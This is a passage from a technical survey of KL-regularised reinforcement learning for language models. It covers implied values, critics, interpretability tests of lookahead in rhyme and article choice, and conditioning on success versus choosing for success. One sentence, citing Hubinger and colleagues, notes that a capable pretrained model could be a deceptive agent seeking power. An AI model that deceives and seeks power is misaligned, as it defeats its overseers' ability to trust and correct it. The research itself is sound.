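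If the network cannot represent the target, the best fit depends on the loss. Zhang points out that regression on the log ratios minimises their squared error over the training texts, while the usual objective minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$. The same network could therefore end up with different implied values with each loss, even if the reward and $\beta$ are the same.

Some algorithms have a different target. Zhang's main token-level method trains the model toward the target built from ordinary advantages, which gives B a probability of 0.553 in the A/B example. Even when training fully succeeds, the log ratio is then 1.017 instead of 0.931.

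The reference can also change. Zhang measures the divergence from the checkpoint that generated the data, and Choi and colleagues update their reference after every round. If each round reached its tilted distribution exactly, with the same rewards and the same $\beta$, the model after $n$ rounds would be the base model tilted at temperature $\beta/n$. Two rounds at $\beta=0.5$ would equal one at $\beta=0.25$. Anyone who reads values from the final model needs to know this history to convert them into units of reward.

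Summing log ratios over a text can miss changes in value when the agent uses tools. Suppose an agent has only one possible action, and a tool then succeeds or fails at random. Training cannot change the probability of the action, so its log ratio is zero whether the tool succeeds or fails, although the rewards differ. The value changes when the tool's output arrives, and the log ratios of the agent's own tokens don't include that change.

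### Critics and implied values

PPO trains an explicit value estimate, called a critic, alongside the model. The critic is often a second output of the same network. It takes a prefix and predicts the reward that the current model $q$ will obtain from there, minus the remaining penalty for diverging from the base model:

$$V^q(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q(\cdot\mid s)}\!\left[r(x)-\beta\log\frac{q(x\mid s)}{p_0(x\mid s)}\right].$$

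PPO uses a critic's predictions to identify which tokens turned out better than expected. A critic gives an absolute value from a single network, unlike a log ratio.

At the exact optimum, the quantity in brackets equals $V(s)$ for every continuation, so a perfect critic would output the soft value. Earlier in training, the critic and the log ratios can give completely different values, because the critic estimates how well the current model is likely to do and the log ratios measure how far training has changed its choices. Before the first update, the tuned model is identical to the base model, so every log ratio is zero, which implies equal values for A and B. An accurate critic for that model would output 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B.

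Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, combine the two. They define the value of adding token $a$ to prefix $s$ as

$$Q(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p_0(a\mid s)}+V_\theta(s),$$

where a separate output of the network supplies $V_\theta(s)$. The log ratios provide the comparisons between tokens, and $V_\theta$ provides the level that they leave open. Training fits $Q$ to estimates of the eventual return, which updates the model's probabilities without a separate loss for them. At an unfinished prefix, the one-step error is

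$$V_\theta(sa)-V_\theta(s)-\beta\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{p_0(a\mid s)}.$$

This is $\beta$ times Zhang's residual, with the learned value in place of the exact one. In principle, one could compute the same quantity for any model with a critic, to see how well the critic agrees with the model's log ratios.

Brown and colleagues prove that their updates are equivalent to those of a modified PPO. On summaries and dialogue with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, their method did about as well as PPO on the penalised objective, and a language model judge preferred its responses. Linking the two estimates therefore did not hurt performance in these tests. Ordinary PPO has no term that directly requires its critic and log ratios to agree.

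Choi and colleagues obtained better results without a critic. On the assistant task with Llama-3.2-3B, PPO reached an average reward of 0.87 and OREO, another method with a token-level value network, reached 0.88. GRPO, which has no critic, reached 2.01, and their own method reached 3.37. They attribute OREO's weak results to the difficulty of training an accurate value network. That is plausible, but the methods without critics also drew several responses per prompt while PPO drew only one, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the critic.

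### Training without a penalty

Many recent training runs leave out the KL penalty, so they no longer have the tilted distribution as a target. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to speed up learning. The developers of GLM-5 removed it for this reason, and the recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. For TMax, a training recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set $\beta$ to zero.

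Newer recipes for training agents limit how far each update can move the model from the one that generated the latest data. This keeps individual updates stable but does not keep the final model close to the original.

Without the penalty, an optimal model's log ratios can contain little information about value. Suppose only good endings count in the A/B example. One optimal model is the base model conditioned on success, whose first-token log ratios are 1.24 for B and −0.96 for A. These are the logarithms of $0.9/0.26$ and $0.1/0.26$, the chance of success after each token divided by the overall chance. Another always writes B with a good ending. Its log ratio for A is minus infinity, which would imply that A can never succeed, although the base model succeeds after A 10% of the time.

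There is some reason to expect training to end nearer the first model than the second. Lambert cites Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that a model learning from its own samples tends towards high-reward solutions close to the base model. Of the distributions that always succeed, the closest to the base model is the conditional one, whose log ratios have a clear meaning. But this tendency does not guarantee that training will reach the conditional distribution. In the Lean experiments of Kruszewski and colleagues, training without the penalty reduced the range of theorems the model could prove, which suggests that it ended some distance from that distribution. Lambert also shows a run of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with $\beta=0$, in which the reward climbed over about a million episodes while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Log ratios from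 such a run may depend heavily on which checkpoint is used.

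## Testing language models for lookahead

The log ratio is only indirect evidence that a tuned model takes the text still to come into account, because a log ratio can be computed for any two models. More direct tests examine what a model writes, its internal activations, or the effects of changing those activations. Most of these tests use tasks without a reward, such as rhyming, in which a later word constrains the earlier ones.

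### Four kinds of evidence

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the example of a model continuing the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so the model has to choose an article that suits a noun it has not written yet. The example is simple enough to show what each kind of test can establish.

The weakest evidence of lookahead is behaviour that suits a later goal. A model that writes "an" here may have already chosen "accountant", or "an" may simply be common after phrases about financial records, in which case the model can get the article right without predicting the noun. Rhymes are ambiguous in the same way. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) contrasts planning with improvisation, in which the model writes a line word by word and chooses a rhyming word only at the last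 position. In FUDGE's couplets, a separate classifier explains why the early words allow for the rhyme, but an ordinary language model has no such classifier.

Probes provide somewhat better evidence. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something, here the word "accountant", from the model's activations at a single token. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information. This matters only if the probe beats a predictor that sees just the text, since "financial records" already suggests an accountant. Even then, the model may not use the information. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict many of its later tokens, but the task requires no planning.

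Experimenters can also look for internal candidates, meaning parts of the activations that represent a particular later word before the model writes the words leading up to it. A candidate might affect only that later word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of "Austin" could be active at "Texas" and later cause the model to write "Austin", but the model would probably write "is" even without that representation.

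The best evidence comes from changing the model's representation of a candidate word and observing the effect on the words before it. If weakening "accountant" makes "an" less likely, the later noun affects the present token. Hanna and Ameisen call this latent planning only if the representation causes the model both to write the later word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* sets a stricter second condition, that the representation must influence all the tokens leading up to the word. Even a successful intervention doesn't show how the model arrived at the candidate, or whether the candidate matters as much at its normal strength.

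### Later words in earlier activations

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, first measured how far ahead a probe can predict tokens in ordinary text. They trained probes on models' continuations of passages from the Pile, a large text collection. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing from overall token frequencies.

Ma and Rui got a different result with couplets. They had models write the second lines of 1,200 couplets, then trained probes on 1,000 of them to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at the line break before it. That word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but the probes predicted it far better than they had predicted ordinary text at that distance. In the larger models, the probes were also more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the second line. This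 gap grew from 0.11 in the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, to 0.38 in the largest, with 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3 models of up to eight billion parameters, the gap was not distinguishable from zero.

These probes did not have to outperform a predictor based on the text. The prompt contains the word to rhyme with, which is enough to narrow down the answer using a rhyming dictionary. The activations at the line break may therefore encode only the sound to be matched. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the activations could encode this sound without any later computation using it.

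An experiment by Hanna and Ameisen shows that a successful probe can be misleading. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt often predicted which of four common animals the model was about to mention. For Llama 3 8B, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer.

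They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the animal should have changed to match. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested, and most of the time the original animal stayed. The choice could still depend on information spread over several tokens, which this intervention would miss. But the sentences themselves showed little sign of preparing for a particular animal. One introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that would fit many other animals.

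### Articles and verbs that suit a later word

The test of "a" versus "an" gives better evidence, although the word that determines the choice comes only one step later. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, most of which called for "a". All the models did well when "a" was correct, but the two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, chose "a" every time. Only the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest whose internals they examined, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

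To look inside the models, the researchers used transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that reproduce the output of one part of a model through a large set of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally stands for one concept. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is" and activated other features that raised the probability of "an".

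Setting the features for the later noun to zero made "an" less likely where the model had chosen it correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the model had failed to choose it. Boosting randomly chosen features did not help. The effects were much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, so that the noun features could act only directly on the output. The noun features therefore worked largely through the features that promote "an". The interventions had almost no effect on cases that needed "a", the article the models tended to write by default.

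Hanna and Ameisen's verb task addresses the possibility that a model might begin "an accountant" as a single stock phrase. If the text says that there were five dogs and four left, then "Now there" should continue with "is", because the number after the verb is 1. The smallest models mostly produced "are", but when given the wrong verb, they still produced the correct number, as in "there are 1 dog". They could compute the number but did not use it to select the verb. Models with at least eight billion parameters produced "is" every time, and interventions on features for the number changed the verb.

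In the article task, the four- and eight-billion-parameter models also had features for the later noun, but far fewer of these features were active when the models got "an" wrong than when they got it right. This suggests that part of the mechanism appears before it works reliably.

### Rhyme words before the line

Rhyme can reveal lookahead over longer distances. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, completed a couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active on the line break, before the model began the second line. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that ended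 in "habit" and contained no comparison.

This meets the criterion of an internal candidate that changes the words leading up to it. To test how general the effect was, the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. Some of these lines prepared for the word, for instance by mentioning a meadow before "green". In another, a chatbot "tried to be helpful and green", and nothing before "green" prepares for it. The 70% therefore measures how often the injection determined the last word, and the share of lines that prepared for that word is probably lower.

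The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Their method may have missed some, or the model may not always settle on a word early. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders cannot examine.

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged each model's activations over 85 first lines. They used the difference between two sounds' averages as a steering vector. Adding 1.5 times this vector at a single token of a new first line changed the rhyme of the second line. In all but two models, which rhymed poorly even without steering, the steered lines had the new sound about as often as unsteered lines had the right one.

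In most models, steering worked only at the last word of the first line. This alone does not show that the model chose the rhyme early, because steering there effectively changes the word that the next line has to rhyme with. A model that improvises could write most of the next line without using the rhyme, then attend to the altered word at the end and match its new sound.

Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words in between. They took second lines a model had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the same model supply the last word again. All 23 models supplied words with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. With lines written under steering, the models favoured the new rhyme sound about as strongly. For example, Gemma 2 under steering wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" in place of a line that ended with "true joy will sing".

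Without steering, some of this effect could come from the topic. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be followed by a line about darkness, which makes "light" a likely ending whether or not the model is preparing a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the wording of the first line stays the same. It may not remove the problem, since an average over many lines can also capture their usual topic.

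### Where the rhyme information is

Ma and Rui tested whether models use the information that their probes found at the line break. They ran a model on pairs of first lines that differed in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one run into the other. If these activations control the rhyme, the second line should rhyme with the last word from the run they were copied from. The table shows how often this happened when they copied the activations of all layers at one token, using five pairs of lines and 20 samples for each.

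| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model relied on its activations at the line break to produce the rhyme. In the other models, probes could predict the rhyme from these activations, especially in the larger models, but changing the activations had almost no effect on the rhyme. This is direct evidence that a model's activations can contain information the model doesn't use.

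In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers, and the line break controlled it from around layer 30 of 62. Copying a single layer at the line break changed the rhyme in up to 63% of cases (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Copying only what these heads brought from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, while random sets of heads had no effect. Maar and colleagues independently steered this model at the line break.

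The experiment shows where the model stores the rhyme information, but not whether that information is a word the model has already chosen or only a sound to match later. It also measured only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show whether the model chose the earlier words to lead up to that rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen tested the words before the rhyme in Qwen3 and came to a more negative conclusion than Maar and colleagues. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound and injected features for another. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. The injection also changed the words before the rhyme, but apparently without making the new rhyme more likely. When they removed the last word and kept the injected features active, the model supplied the new rhyme about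 equally often after the altered line and after the original one.

The difference may be due to the tests. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the injected features active, which may have masked a small contribution from the words. They also acknowledge that their procedure for finding rhyme features missed many of them.

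Both studies suggest that most of the preparation happens late in the line. Maar and colleagues found that in four couplets, two attention heads in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 carried much of the steering effect, usually towards the end of the line. Qwen3 shows little sign of preparation when it begins the second line. Features that mark the approaching end of the line then direct attention back to the first line, and the rhyme sound enters the computation. Hanna and Ameisen also found some features for particular words, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in the middle of ordinary stories, only about 10% of the largest model's outputs contained the word, remained coherent and adapted the words before it. Lookahead in Qwen3 therefore seems rare over a whole line but plausible over a short phrase.

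### Preparation or by-product

Activations that help a model predict later words may not have arisen for that purpose. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something at the current token that is useless for predicting the next token but will help later. The other is the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, that the information that best helps predict the next token also happens to help with later ones.

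Ordinary training allows for both. Let $\theta_i$ be the network's parameters as used at position $i$, and let $\ell_j$ be the prediction loss at position $j$. The gradient that training follows is

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\ge i}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j.$$

The terms with $j>i$ adjust the computation at one position to improve predictions at later ones. Wu and colleagues also trained "myopic" models without these terms. Any information a myopic model computes that is useful at later positions is a by-product of predicting the next token, so the difference in loss between ordinary and myopic training measures how much pre-caching helps.

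The first experiment used a task in which pre-caching should matter. The model reads a series of random numbers. At each position it has to output either the current number or a sum computed from the previous ten, which requires the sine of ten times each number. A small network can easily compute one sine per position and store it, but computing all ten at once is hard. When the sum was required 30% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03. Always answering zero would have given a loss of 1.26. The difference remained large (0.096 against 1.10) when the sum was required only 1% of the time, so the ordinary model learned to store results that it would usually not need.

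The difference was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 design on short passages of web text. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A third network, which could not use information from earlier positions, had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, and nearly all the useful information at this scale could have been a by-product of predicting the next token. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in a series of models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. These models are all small by current standards, so the trend is probably more relevant to today's models than the GPT-2 figure.

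Even clear pre-caching would fall short of the lookahead that exact sampling requires. In next-token training, the text supplies each token regardless of what the model predicted. The loss at later positions can therefore change what the network stores, but it cannot teach the model to prefer tokens that lead to better continuations. Reinforcement learning can do this, because the model's own choices determine what follows. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may face more pressure to plan.

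### Failures on star graphs

In the star-graph task described earlier, models trained on next-token prediction chose the first step no better than chance. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) attribute such failures to teacher forcing, which means giving the model the correct earlier tokens during training.

Suppose there are five paths of five steps each. Once the text has supplied the first step, the model can find each of the other four by looking up the only edge that leads onwards, so it can learn to predict these four tokens perfectly without using the goal. Only the first step requires lookahead, and guessing it gives a loss of $\log5\approx1.61$ on that token. Training on the other four tokens doesn't help the network learn to predict the first one better.

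The same path is easy to write backwards, because at each step from the goal only one edge leads towards the centre, and the model would only have to look it up. The failure therefore depends on the order of writing and on what the training signal encourages. It does not mean that the network lacks the necessary information.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites Bachmann and Nagarajan's finding that models perform better when trained to use this reverse route. It also runs its own tests on a path-finding task and on text generated from a grammar. It compresses each model's activations before the final layer into a short code, then measures how much information the code contains about later tokens. On the grammar text, the information declined steadily the further ahead the tokens were. On the path-finding task, it stayed comparatively high, both for models trained on the next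 token alone and for models trained to predict several tokens at once. Next-token training can therefore produce activations that carry information about distant tokens when the task demands it. Like a probe, this measurement does not show that the information affects the choice of the next token.

The guided sampler of Zhou and colleagues solves star graphs, but a separate scorer does the lookahead, so we can infer little about the guided network from the sampler's success.

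### Looking for a learned value

A planned word differs from a value because a value covers every possible continuation, while a feature for "rabbit" represents a single ending. Claude 3.5 Haiku did represent alternatives when its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active. But the experiment had no reward and did not test whether the strength of each feature reflected how well the line was likely to turn out.

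Two of the studies compare base models with tuned ones. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rhymed better and generally scored higher on measures of planning, and they suggest that further training may strengthen planning. However, all their rhyming measures were correlated, so the tuned models may just be better at recognising that the task calls for a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found that the base Qwen3 models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the tuned models were much better at choosing "is", but they compared only the models' outputs. Instruction tuning usually includes training on sample responses, so neither comparison isolates the effect of a reward.

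None of these studies compares a base model with its reward-tuned version and finds that training added a value estimate that drives the choice of tokens. Predicting reward from activations would not be enough to show this. Prefix scorers and critics predict reward because developers train them to, so their success does not show that the model writing the text contains or uses such an estimate. The base model might also already represent the chance of success, since whether a proof is going well affects what its author is likely to write next. Training might then only connect this existing estimate to the output.

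Networks that play games allow stronger tests than couplets do, because the rules determine which futures are possible and a program can work out which later moves matter. Ma and Rui cite work on Othello in which a network represented the current state of the board and experimenters could manipulate this representation, though this concerns the present position rather than future ones. They also cite Jenner and colleagues (2024), who found mechanistic evidence of learned lookahead in a chess-playing network. In chess, a search program can identify a later move that makes the present one good, so experimenters can look for a representation of that later move in the network and test whether removing it changes the present choice. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, has the same advantage. A box pushed into the wrong corner can never come out, and a program can work out in advance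 which pushes make a level unsolvable.

A comparable test on a tuned language model could use a small task in which the exact values are known. Experimenters would look for an estimate of $V$ in the activations of both the base model and the tuned model, then change it and observe the next-token probabilities. Under the exact rule, changing the estimate for one candidate token by $\Delta V$ should multiply that token's odds by $e^{\Delta V/\beta}$. In the earlier example with tokens A and B at $\beta=0.5$, lowering the estimate for B from 0.95 to 0.25, the value of A, should reduce B's probability from 0.51 to its base level of 0.20. The same change in the base model should have no such effect, even if that model also contains the estimate. A model that had only learned to favour B at the first token would have no estimate to change.

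## Whether implicit value estimation counts as planning

Even if experimenters found an estimate of future reward in a tuned model, people could still disagree about whether the model plans, because they use the word in at least three ways. In the loosest sense, a system plans if it makes the choices it would make after weighing the possible outcomes, however it arrives at them. A stricter sense requires the system to have an estimate of future reward and use it to choose. The strictest requires a search at run time, in which the system represents several possible continuations and compares them to make its choice.

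The next-token rule guarantees planning only in the loosest sense, and only for an exact sampler. It determines the sampler's probabilities but not how the sampler computes them.

| System | Chooses as if it had weighed the outcomes | Holds an estimate of future reward | Searches at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored table of exact next-token probabilities | yes | no | no |
| Rejection sampling | yes | no | yes, by trying whole texts |
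| Prefix scorer used token by token | approximately | yes | one token ahead |
| Resampling or backtracking with a scorer | approximately | yes | yes |
| Fine-tuned model | approximately at best | unknown | unknown |

The stored table would be far too large to build for real texts, but it shows that the right behaviour requires neither an estimate nor a search.

### The case that conditioning is planning

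One research tradition defines planning as the calculation that produces the tilted distribution. In *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, Attias (2003) treats actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities, and defines planning as computing the posterior distribution over actions, given that the system reaches its goal within a certain number of steps. If we take tokens as the actions, the base model as the prior and $O=1$ as reaching the goal, this posterior is the tilted distribution. By this definition, an exact sampler plans regardless of how it works internally.

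*Planning as Inference* (Botvinick and Toussaint, 2012) describes a psychological version, in which an agent assumes that it will receive a reward and infers which actions make that assumption most plausible. The agent looks for the maximum-likelihood policy, the action probabilities under which reward is most likely. Unlike the posterior, which also assumes success, this policy doesn't keep the base model's preferences. In the example with tokens A and B, it would always write B with a good ending, while the tilted distribution begins with B only 51% of the time at $\beta=0.5$.

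In *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, Levine (2018) shows that when the result of every action is certain, conditioning on success makes the sequence with the highest total reward the most probable one. Finding the most probable sequence is then the same as planning the best one. Levine's basic model gives all actions equal prior probability, but a base model's probabilities can be included by adding their logarithms to the reward. He also distinguishes a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, from a policy, which gives action probabilities for every situation. In these terms, the most probable text under the tilted distribution would be a plan, while the next-token rule is a policy.

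A standard planning algorithm would compute the same values that appear in the rule. Blondel and colleagues treat prefixes as nodes in a graph, with each token leading from one node to the next. The recursion for the soft value is then a soft version of finding the best path through the graph. They conclude that a next-token model "inherently has the ability to look ahead" if it learns the right logits.

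With FUDGE, the planning is easier to see in the text. Yang and Klein write that it "naturally plans for the future" and give two examples. In the first, the second line of a couplet has to rhyme with "fear" at its tenth syllable. After seven syllables ("for this shall be the end. That's"), FUDGE could have written "clear", but the rhyme would have come two syllables too early. It wrote "pretty" first, so that "clear" supplied the tenth syllable. In the second, FUDGE had to write about space, a topic defined by a list of words. It introduced a "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on the list, and this led naturally to "Earth", which was.

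A human poet who did this would seem to be planning, but FUDGE's rhyme predictor only estimates the chance that the line will end with the right sound. It could have scored "pretty" highly because two-syllable adverbs often come before a final stressed word, without representing "clear". The example therefore meets the two weaker criteria, and may or may not meet the strictest.

The argument from definitions has a similar gap. Attias's planner has a model of how actions lead to states, and it infers the actions when given a problem. A tuned network might produce the same posterior because training stored the answer in its weights. A definition that mentions only the posterior counts both as planning. That generality is mathematically appealing, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to know what the network does.

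### Stored values and every model's lookahead

Psychologists distinguish two ways of pursuing a reward. *Goal-directed decision making as probabilistic inference* (Solway and Botvinick, 2012) describes a habit system, which stores associations between situations and responses shaped by past rewards, and a goal-oriented system, which selects actions by their anticipated outcomes. A learned value function looks more like a habit. It is a network, trained on thousands of finished texts, that maps a prefix to a number, and using it doesn't require considering any particular ending.

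A classic way to separate the two systems in animals is to change the outcome after training. For example, experimenters teach a rat to press a lever for food, then make that food unpleasant in another setting. When the rat returns to the lever, it will press less if it presses because it anticipates the food, but will keep pressing for a while if it does so out of habit.

The same test divides the samplers described earlier. Suppose a developer replaces the reward with an unrelated one without further training. Rejection sampling follows the new reward immediately. Ctrl-G does too, if the new requirement fits a finite automaton, because it recomputes its values from the rules. FUDGE keeps steering towards the old property. Q♯ could adapt to a new temperature, because it predicts the whole distribution of old rewards, but not to the new reward. Resampling and backtracking would use the new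 reward to correct finished texts, but the old scorer would still misdirect unfinished ones. By this standard, Ctrl-G is goal-directed and FUDGE is habitual, even though both multiply next-token probabilities by an estimated chance of success.

Those who count learned values as planning can answer that the planning happened during training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists amortised inference among the techniques that become available once we treat control as inference. In amortised inference, a network learns to give in one pass an answer that a program would otherwise have to work out for each case. A tuned language model might be an amortised planner in this sense, much as a chess master recognises a good move without calculating. The description fits when the network has learned the right answers, but it fits less well for problems unlike those in training,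 such as a large logic formula, where the network's stored estimate would be a guess even though a search could still find a solution.

A separate objection is that looking ahead is too common to mean much. The next-token probabilities of any language model are sums over futures:

$$p_0(a\mid s)=\frac{\sum_{x\text{ begins with }sa}p_0(x)}{\sum_{x\text{ begins with }s}p_0(x)}.$$

The base model has implicit values before any reward enters, and so does a program that picks letters at random. Blondel and colleagues prove a correspondence that turns each of these into a score for whole texts, with its own soft values. If having implicit values were enough for planning, the random program would plan. Log ratios don't show whether a model plans either, since any two models have them.

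The best reply is that planning needs a goal. A base model weights each future by its probability, whereas the tilted distribution also weights it according to its reward. Changing the reward therefore changes the tilted distribution's early tokens even if the base model stays the same. Requiring a goal excludes the random program but not the stored table, which one could compile in advance for any reward.

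This is why some would judge whether a model plans by its internal mechanism. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list at least nine things that a capable pretrained model might be, from "a loose collection of heuristics" to a deceptive agent seeking power. They stress that we do not know how such a model works internally. Several of these kinds of model could produce the same text in ordinary use and differ only in unusual situations. If so, the way to tell whether a model plans is to intervene on its activations, as in the experiments on rhymes and articles. The answer may differ between models, and even between tasks within one model.

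Planning can happen in a model's written reasoning rather than in its activations. The model can propose two approaches to a problem, estimate how each would turn out and follow the better one. This is a search at run time by the strictest criterion, provided that the written comparison determines the choice. An experimenter can check this by editing the comparison to favour the other approach and seeing whether the model switches. Such a model could plan in its text even if its weights encoded only habits for writing good reasoning.

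### When chance decides the outcome

In all the examples so far, the sampler writes every token after the prompt. Conditioning on success differs from choosing for success when something other than the sampler decides part of the outcome.

Suppose an agent can take a safe action, which earns 0.6, or a gamble, which earns 1 or 0 depending on a fair coin. The base model is equally likely to take either, and $\beta=0.2$. To condition on the reward, we weight each complete episode by $e^{r/\beta}$ and add up the weights for each action:

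$$W(\text{safe})=e^{3}=20.1,\qquad W(\text{gamble})=\tfrac12e^{5}+\tfrac12=74.7.$$

Conditioning therefore selects the gamble $74.7/94.8=79\%$ of the time. The gamble earns 0.5 on average, so an agent that maximises its average reward minus $\beta$ times its own divergence from the base model compares $e^{0.6/0.2}=20.1$ with $e^{0.5/0.2}=12.2$ and gambles 38% of the time.

| β | Gamble when conditioning | Average reward obtained | Gamble when choosing | Average reward obtained |
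|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 0.549 | 47.5% | 0.553 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 0.544 | 45% | 0.555 |
| 0.2 | 79% | 0.521 | 38% | 0.562 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.504 | 27% | 0.573 |

The base model averages 0.55, so conditioning on high reward makes the agent do worse than it would with no tilt, and the shortfall grows as the weight on reward increases.

The calculation resembles the earlier one with a safe and a risky token. Preferring the risky token was correct there because the sampler also wrote the ending, so it could raise the chance of a good one from 0.40 to 0.99. Here, under the conditional distribution, the coin likewise lands well in 99.3% of gambles, and the average reward is 0.91. But the agent controls only its action. If it gambles with the 79% probability that the conditional distribution gives, the coin is still fair and the average reward is 0.52.

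Levine traces the problem to an assumption that the agent can influence its surroundings, subject to a penalty. In the example, conditioning values the gamble at $0.2\log74.7=0.863$, which is what it would be worth to someone who could load the coin. That person would have an expected reward of 0.993 and incur a penalty of 0.131 for moving the coin's probability from 0.5 to 0.993. Levine warns that an agent with such values may take extreme risks as long as there is some chance of a high reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the same formula with a temperature and makes the same diagnosis, that it gives too much weight to unlikely but favourable events.

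His correction is to hold the world's probabilities fixed and let only the agent's own choices change. The value function then needs two rules. Where the agent chooses the next token $a$, the soft average still applies, and where the world supplies the next piece of text $o$, an ordinary average replaces it:

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_ap_0(a\mid s)\,e^{V(sa)/\beta}\ \ \text{(agent's turn)},\qquad V(s)=\sum_oP(o\mid s)\,V(so)\ \ \text{(world's turn)}.$$

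The gamble's value falls from 0.863 to 0.5, and the agent gambles 38% of the time. Levine shows that this is still a form of inference, which finds the closest approximation to the conditional distribution among those that leave the world's behaviour unchanged. He calls the result "a bit unsatisfying" because we can no longer simply condition on success and read off the actions.

The exponential also contributes to the risk-taking. If the chance of "success" were equal to the reward itself, it would be 0.6 for the safe action and 0.5 for the gamble, and conditioning on success would select the gamble only 45% of the time. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) calls the usual exponential a "peculiar and arbitrary choice" that researchers have accepted for its mathematical convenience. The paper also has a broader objection, which is that an agent learning about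 its surroundings must sometimes take actions whose value it doesn't know, to learn that value. It therefore works with a different posterior, the probability that the best policy would visit each situation and take each action there, which accounts for the agent's uncertainty about the world.

This difficulty doesn't arise when the model writes all the text itself. As Blondel and colleagues point out, adding a token to a prefix always produces the same longer prefix. The two rules therefore give the same values, and an exact sampler chooses as a KL-regularised planner would. When chance or other people supply part of the text, even the loosest criterion can fail, because conditioning weighs the outcomes as if the agent could influence them.

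### Agents conditioned on high returns

This problem occurs in practice in a family of reinforcement-learning methods. A Decision Transformer is trained on recorded episodes to predict the next action from the episode so far and the total reward, or return, that the episode went on to earn. To use it, one specifies a high return and takes the action it predicts. This is conditioning on success, using a model trained by ordinary supervised learning.

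Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that such an agent can keep making the wrong choice however much data it has. In their example there are three actions, and the recorded episodes take each a third of the time. One action always earns 1. Another earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5, because its losses are large. Among the episodes that earned exactly 1, two thirds took the certain action and one third took the gamble. An agent that imitates those episodes gambles a third of the time, and its average reward is

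$$\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)=-0.17.$$

More data would make the agent's estimate of these fractions more precise but would not solve the problem, because selecting the successful episodes removes all the cases in which the same action lost.

They also prove when asking for an outcome works. Let $s_0,s_1,\dots$ be the situations in an episode, $a_0,a_1,\dots$ the actions, and $z$ the outcome that one asks for. With unlimited data and a network that can fit it, the agent reliably achieves $z$ if and only if

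$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z).$$

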